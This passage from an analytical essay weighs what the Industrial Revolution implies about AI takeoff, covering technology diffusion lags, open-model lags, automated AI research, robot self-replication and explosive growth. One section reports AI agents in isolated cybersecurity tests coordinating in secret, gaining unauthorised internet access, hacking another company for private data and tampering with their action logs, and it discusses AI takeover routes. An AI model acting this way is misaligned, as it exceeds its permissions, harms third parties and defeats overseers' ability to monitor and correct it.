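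Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He finds it much less likely that one company could. A company starting with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would need to double them every month for nine months to exceed the world's $400 trillion. He guesses that the first doublings after human-level AI would each take about a year, though he later came to find much faster ones more plausible. The essay leaves out military force. Nuclear weapons already let countries with small economies deter much larger ones, so 99% of world output might not be enough for domination.

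### Does copying speed up when growth does?

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) estimates how long 25 major technologies took to reach 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years, but lags fell greatly over time. A 2018 post of the same name on the blog Marginal Revolution lists average lags of 130 years for mechanical spindles, 29 for synthetic fibres and 6 for the internet.

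That is a fall of more than twentyfold. The doubling time of world output fell only about fivefold, from roughly 96 years in 1750 on Hanson's model to 19 years recently. Followers' lags therefore shrank even when measured in doublings, which is the opposite of what a leader would need. Some of the fall is probably an artefact, because we can't yet observe a century-long lag for a technology from 1983. But communication did become much faster. In the 1840s, an Indian mill with a faulty British machine waited at least ten months for the maker's reply. By 1866, the telegraph had cut this to days.

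Comin and Mestieri also find that poor countries fell further behind in how much they used each technology after it arrived. On average, countries outside the West used the technologies about half as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for newer inventions. Differences in arrival times explain much of how incomes diverged in the nineteenth century, and differences in use explain the divergence in the twentieth.

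### How far apart AI developers are now

One measure of how fast AI spreads is how far open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

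Kimi's lag had been 64 days when it came out in November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so measuring it at release makes the gap look smaller than it usually is. For earlier models, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

These figures may be too low. The earlier *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret, possibly because developers train their models, deliberately or not, on public questions. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If leading projects stopped publishing and kept their best systems to themselves, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, that would not show up in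 these comparisons until much later.

Comparing these lags with industrial ones requires converting them into doublings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this for the length of tasks that AI can complete. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 0.8 doublings, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. The table applies the same method to Raschka's lags, using METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

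| Follower | Lag in time | Doubling time | Lag in doublings | Leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 30 years behind British output in 1860 | 30 years | 30 years | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Open models (Mozilla) | 4.4 months | 5.5 months | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3.6 months | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 3.6 months | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Kimi's lag, if progress sped up | 93 days | 1 month | 3.1 | 8.3 |

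Measured in doublings, Kimi is about as far behind as a country that trailed Britain by a generation, although its lag in time is more than a hundred times shorter. The comparison is rough because output and task length are different quantities, and Raschka's lags come from a broader set of tests. Military strength can also change faster than either. British output only doubled between 1830 and 1860, but the fleets of the 1850s were obsolete within ten years.

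Kimi's lag of about a quarter of a year is just below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. That end of the range is based on progress at 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, but world output is growing far more slowly than that. A short lag could become dangerous if AI research sped up and followers still needed three months to copy each advance. The leader would then be eight times ahead, as the last row shows.

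Export controls on AI chips are the closest modern equivalent of Britain's machinery bans, and Forethought's essay describes them as a possible first step towards an alliance that outgrows its rivals. They may be easier to enforce, since no single engineer could rebuild the chip industry the way one emigrant could rebuild a spinning machine from memory. So far, though, the controls have not kept the best Chinese models far behind in quality. They could have more effect on how many copies of a model a country can run, since each copy needs chips. Having a technology did not make India rich, and a country with the same AI as its rival but a tenth of the computers would get much less work out of it.

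## Where the comparison between industrialization and AI fails

Steam engines helped produce their own fuel by pumping water out of coal mines, but they could not design better steam engines. Nobody could copy one in an afternoon, and they had no aims of their own. These differences from AI limit what the history of industry can show about AI takeoff, though some support the case for a continuous takeoff and others the case for a discontinuous one.

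### AI that does AI research

AI already does much of the work of building better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI carried out 1% of the company's R&D with people giving only high-level oversight, and by August that share had reached 26%.

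Some researchers think that automating AI research could lead to a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code compress years of AI progress into months or less, without better chips. Better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI. New software can be put to use in research almost as soon as it is ready, whereas new chips and factories take years to build.

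As in the models of economic growth, the loop accelerates only if it outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues express this balance as the returns to research effort, which must be above 1. They cite a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research, the returns stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it down.

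*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the loop is now, using Epoch AI's index of AI abilities. For progress to keep accelerating without extra people or computers, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. At about 60% of the threshold, the loop would eventually multiply the progress that comes from other sources by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, but it could not sustain an acceleration alone. They also find that the loop has been getting stronger. A loop below the threshold today is compatible with the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which apply once AI does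 all the research.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that most such models neglect the time it takes to go round the loop once. Suppose each new AI takes three months to build, and the first is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times as capable as the first, the third eight times as capable as the second, and so on. Capability would rise about 1,000-fold in one year and 69 billion-fold in two. But because only four systems can be built in a year, capability would never become infinite at a finite date, whereas on a hyperbolic curve it would.

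Progress would also come in jumps. The fourth system would be 16 times as capable as the third, with no system in between, so the slightly worse version that Christiano expects to come first would never exist. Developers could soften the jumps by improving a system after its main training, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible this way.

The research loop is a good reason not to infer slow progress in AI from slow progress in steam. Besiroglu replied, in the 2025 podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power grew enormously, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and economic growth depended on all of these changes.

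Steam's later history supports Besiroglu. According to the figures in Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), British steam power grew about 60-fold between 1830 and 1910. The real cost of a horsepower halved between 1870 and 1910, but the saving added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

But this argument is more about output than about what AI can do. Mechanical power didn't invent anything, whereas AI could become far better at research even if hospitals and courts didn't change. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can speed up in the narrow abilities that improve algorithms without speeding up in the broader abilities that raise output.

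### Workers that can be copied

Britain's early lead depended partly on people who were hard to replace. In his 2019 lecture *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, Mokyr emphasises the engineers, instrument-makers and millwrights who turned inventors' plans into working machines, and who were better than their counterparts anywhere else. Each of them needed years of training, and emigration moved their skills abroad only one person at a time, as when Samuel Slater took his to Rhode Island.

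A trained AI is a set of files, and its owner can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, the automated workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

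An AI system's skills can be copied with its files, which weakens any forecast that relies on the slow spread of industrial skills. Copying also makes a lead harder to keep, since a rival who steals the files gets the whole AI workforce at once.

The reply is that a million copies of an AI would do much less than a million times the work of one. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others. If research output rose with the square root of the number of researchers, a workforce 100 times as large would produce only ten times as much. The copies also need computers for their experiments. Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

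### Access, use and reorganisation

Crafts puts steam's main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's main effect in America about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Steam's effect came late partly because engines improved slowly. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that needed 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth, so fuel efficiency doubled about every 50 years. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two thirds every year.

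Factory layout was more of an obstacle for electricity. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the jump in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to a new kind of factory that was designed around electric power and needed less fixed capital and less labour.

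AI has reached people much faster than industrial technologies did. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Industrial lags of 40 or 80 years are therefore poor evidence that AI will take as long.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people can get AI tools instantly but still need time to integrate them in a meaningful way, according to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which summarises one of their essays. A law firm, for example, can give every lawyer a chatbot in a day, but it needs far longer to settle who checks the work and who is liable for mistakes. In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". Prospect reports that he expects this "normal" technology to change the world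 as much as electricity or the internet did.

Critics object to calling AI a "normal" technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts it in the same class as earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and asks what work they would move to if machines replaced brains too.

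Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI that can do a whole job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like trains or cars, because an employer can hand a skilled worker a task without redesigning the firm. Binder thinks slow adoption would, at worst, delay explosive growth by a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for hospitals, schools and law firms, but much less so for AI companies, where AI is already taking over research quickly. How much the slow adopters matter depends on whether the transformation will come mainly from superhuman researchers or from automating everyday work, a question that Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* raises. If it comes mainly from superhuman researchers, a few companies could start it while everyone else was still reorganising.

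### How fast machines could build machines

Research alone doesn't produce steel or houses. Kishtainy notes that much of the economy is physical, and that machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take it over. Steam-age machines also helped make other machines, but every new one needed people to run it.

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, agree that physical industry will change later than software and more slowly at first. Physical tasks are more varied, data about them is scarce, and a new robot design takes years to reach millions of units. But they think the delay could be short. First, AI would direct human workers through phones and sensors. Davidson and Hadshar guess this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. Much later, the machines might work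 at the scale of atoms.

They estimate in two ways how quickly the robots could double in number:

- American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, so machines could make their own value again in about two years. AI management might make them two to four times as productive, which cuts this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. Working day and night, and twice as fast as an average worker, it would do work worth $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises this to between one and two years, and replacing human office work with AI brings it back down to about one.

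Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. From other industries, Davidson and Hadshar infer that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. That is the hyperbolic growth law again, with B between 1 and 0.2. If the first doubling takes a year, the law gives:

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | B | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Length of the tenth doubling |
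|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5.8 years | 15 weeks |

The top row goes beyond their guess at the physical limit. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, judging by how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply.

Binder estimates a similar starting speed using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another. With 2017 technology but no human labour, the whole industrial system could double about once a year, or every 20 months if people reinvested half of output. It grows much more slowly now because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and extra factories would have nobody to staff them. In a longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also lets producers adapt their methods, which shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months.

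A factory system that copies itself can keep growing exponentially without new ideas, whereas software improves only if research keeps succeeding. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for self-reinforcing growth stronger for physical industry than for software.

These calculations weaken the claim that physical limits would hold AI-driven growth to the pace of the steam age, but they don't imply that growth would jump. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, which has few robots and too few machine tools to build many. In that model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. If total output followed the same path, and one-year doublings came only afterwards, takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test.

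Critics of these estimates focus on their assumptions. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspects that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be the hardest part, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. The forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), a podcast with Binder, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, since Binder assumes that AI able to do every remote job could also operate any machine, and Davidson and Hadshar start from robots that AI already controls as well as people control their bodies. However, tasks that AI can't do might not limit growth for a while. Binder calculates that if one task in 20 were left to people, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short again.

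### Growth rates without a precedent

Industrialization never produced growth of 30% a year in a leading economy. Britain's output per head rose by 2.4% a year in its best period, or 27% in a decade. An economy growing at 30% a year becomes almost 14 times as large in a decade. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that Davidson's 2021 study gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100.

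Nothing in the historical record shows that annual growth in world output could rise from its recent 3.7% to 30% in a decade or two. This is a problem for anyone who uses the Industrial Revolution to argue that 30% growth is likely. Defenders of explosive growth can answer that reaching 30% would take only an eightfold rise, and that the growth rate has already risen more than thirtyfold since the years 500 to 1000, but that earlier increase took a thousand years.

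The historical record doesn't set an upper limit on how much AI could speed up growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, much as earlier general purpose technologies did. Kishtainy cites William Nordhaus, whose tests suggest that the economy is far from meeting most of the conditions for runaway growth. But those tests apply to an economy in which people still did nearly all the work. Binder similarly objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited forecast, that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years, in effect assumed that AI would stay as it was in 2023.

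The case for 30% growth therefore has to come from models of how AI and robots would produce things, and those models can have errors that historical growth rates wouldn't reveal. Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling is based only on what industries buy from one another and the equipment they own, not on past growth rates.

### Machines with no aims of their own

Steam boilers exploded and killed people, but steam engines could not try to evade their operators' control, as AI agents can. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

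*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that people eventually brought every past technological upheaval, including the Industrial Revolution, under control with new norms and institutions. That is reassuring about pollution, factory accidents and lost jobs, but it is not evidence about technology that can plan and hide what it is doing. The paper itself lists autonomous agents among the ways AI might break with the past. The Industrial Revolution doesn't support Yudkowsky here either. No industrial machines tried to seize control, so the precedent can't show how often such attempts would succeed.

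A continuous takeoff would usually give people more time to notice and correct harmful AI behaviour. Davidson and Hadshar add that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new factories and robots, so slow construction could delay some of them. But people designed each new generation of industrial engines, and automated research removes that safeguard. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to spot problems, and that an AI with harmful aims could pass those aims on to its successors.

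AI could also let some people take control from others. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Industrialization did not end that dependence, but an automated economy and army could.

### One event, many matching features

The Industrial Revolution is a single event, and everyone who uses it as evidence already knows how it turned out. It also has so many features that people can cite true facts about it to support an expectation of either gradual or sudden change. Steam took decades to raise productivity, but economic growth also rose permanently above its earlier range.

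People have also used the Industrial Revolution to support quite different stories. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, dates its start to about 1700 and argues that it began the terminal phase of human existence, in a spiral of growth that resembles the development of a cancer. Makrehchi takes the same event as proof that societies absorb rapid change. A writer can also date the start to around 1600 using English productivity, or around 1850 using world output, without getting a fact wrong. The choice determines whether European conquest appears to come before or after industrial growth.

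A single case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens or which of its features would appear again under different conditions. To decide which feature of the Industrial Revolution carries over to AI, a forecaster needs a theory of what caused growth then and what will cause it now, and most of the evidence about present causes has to come from AI itself. For example, applying Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires estimating whether a one-point gain in capability makes research 9% or 15% more productive. AI companies could publish the figures needed for that estimate, and the result would not depend on how anyone interprets the eighteenth century.
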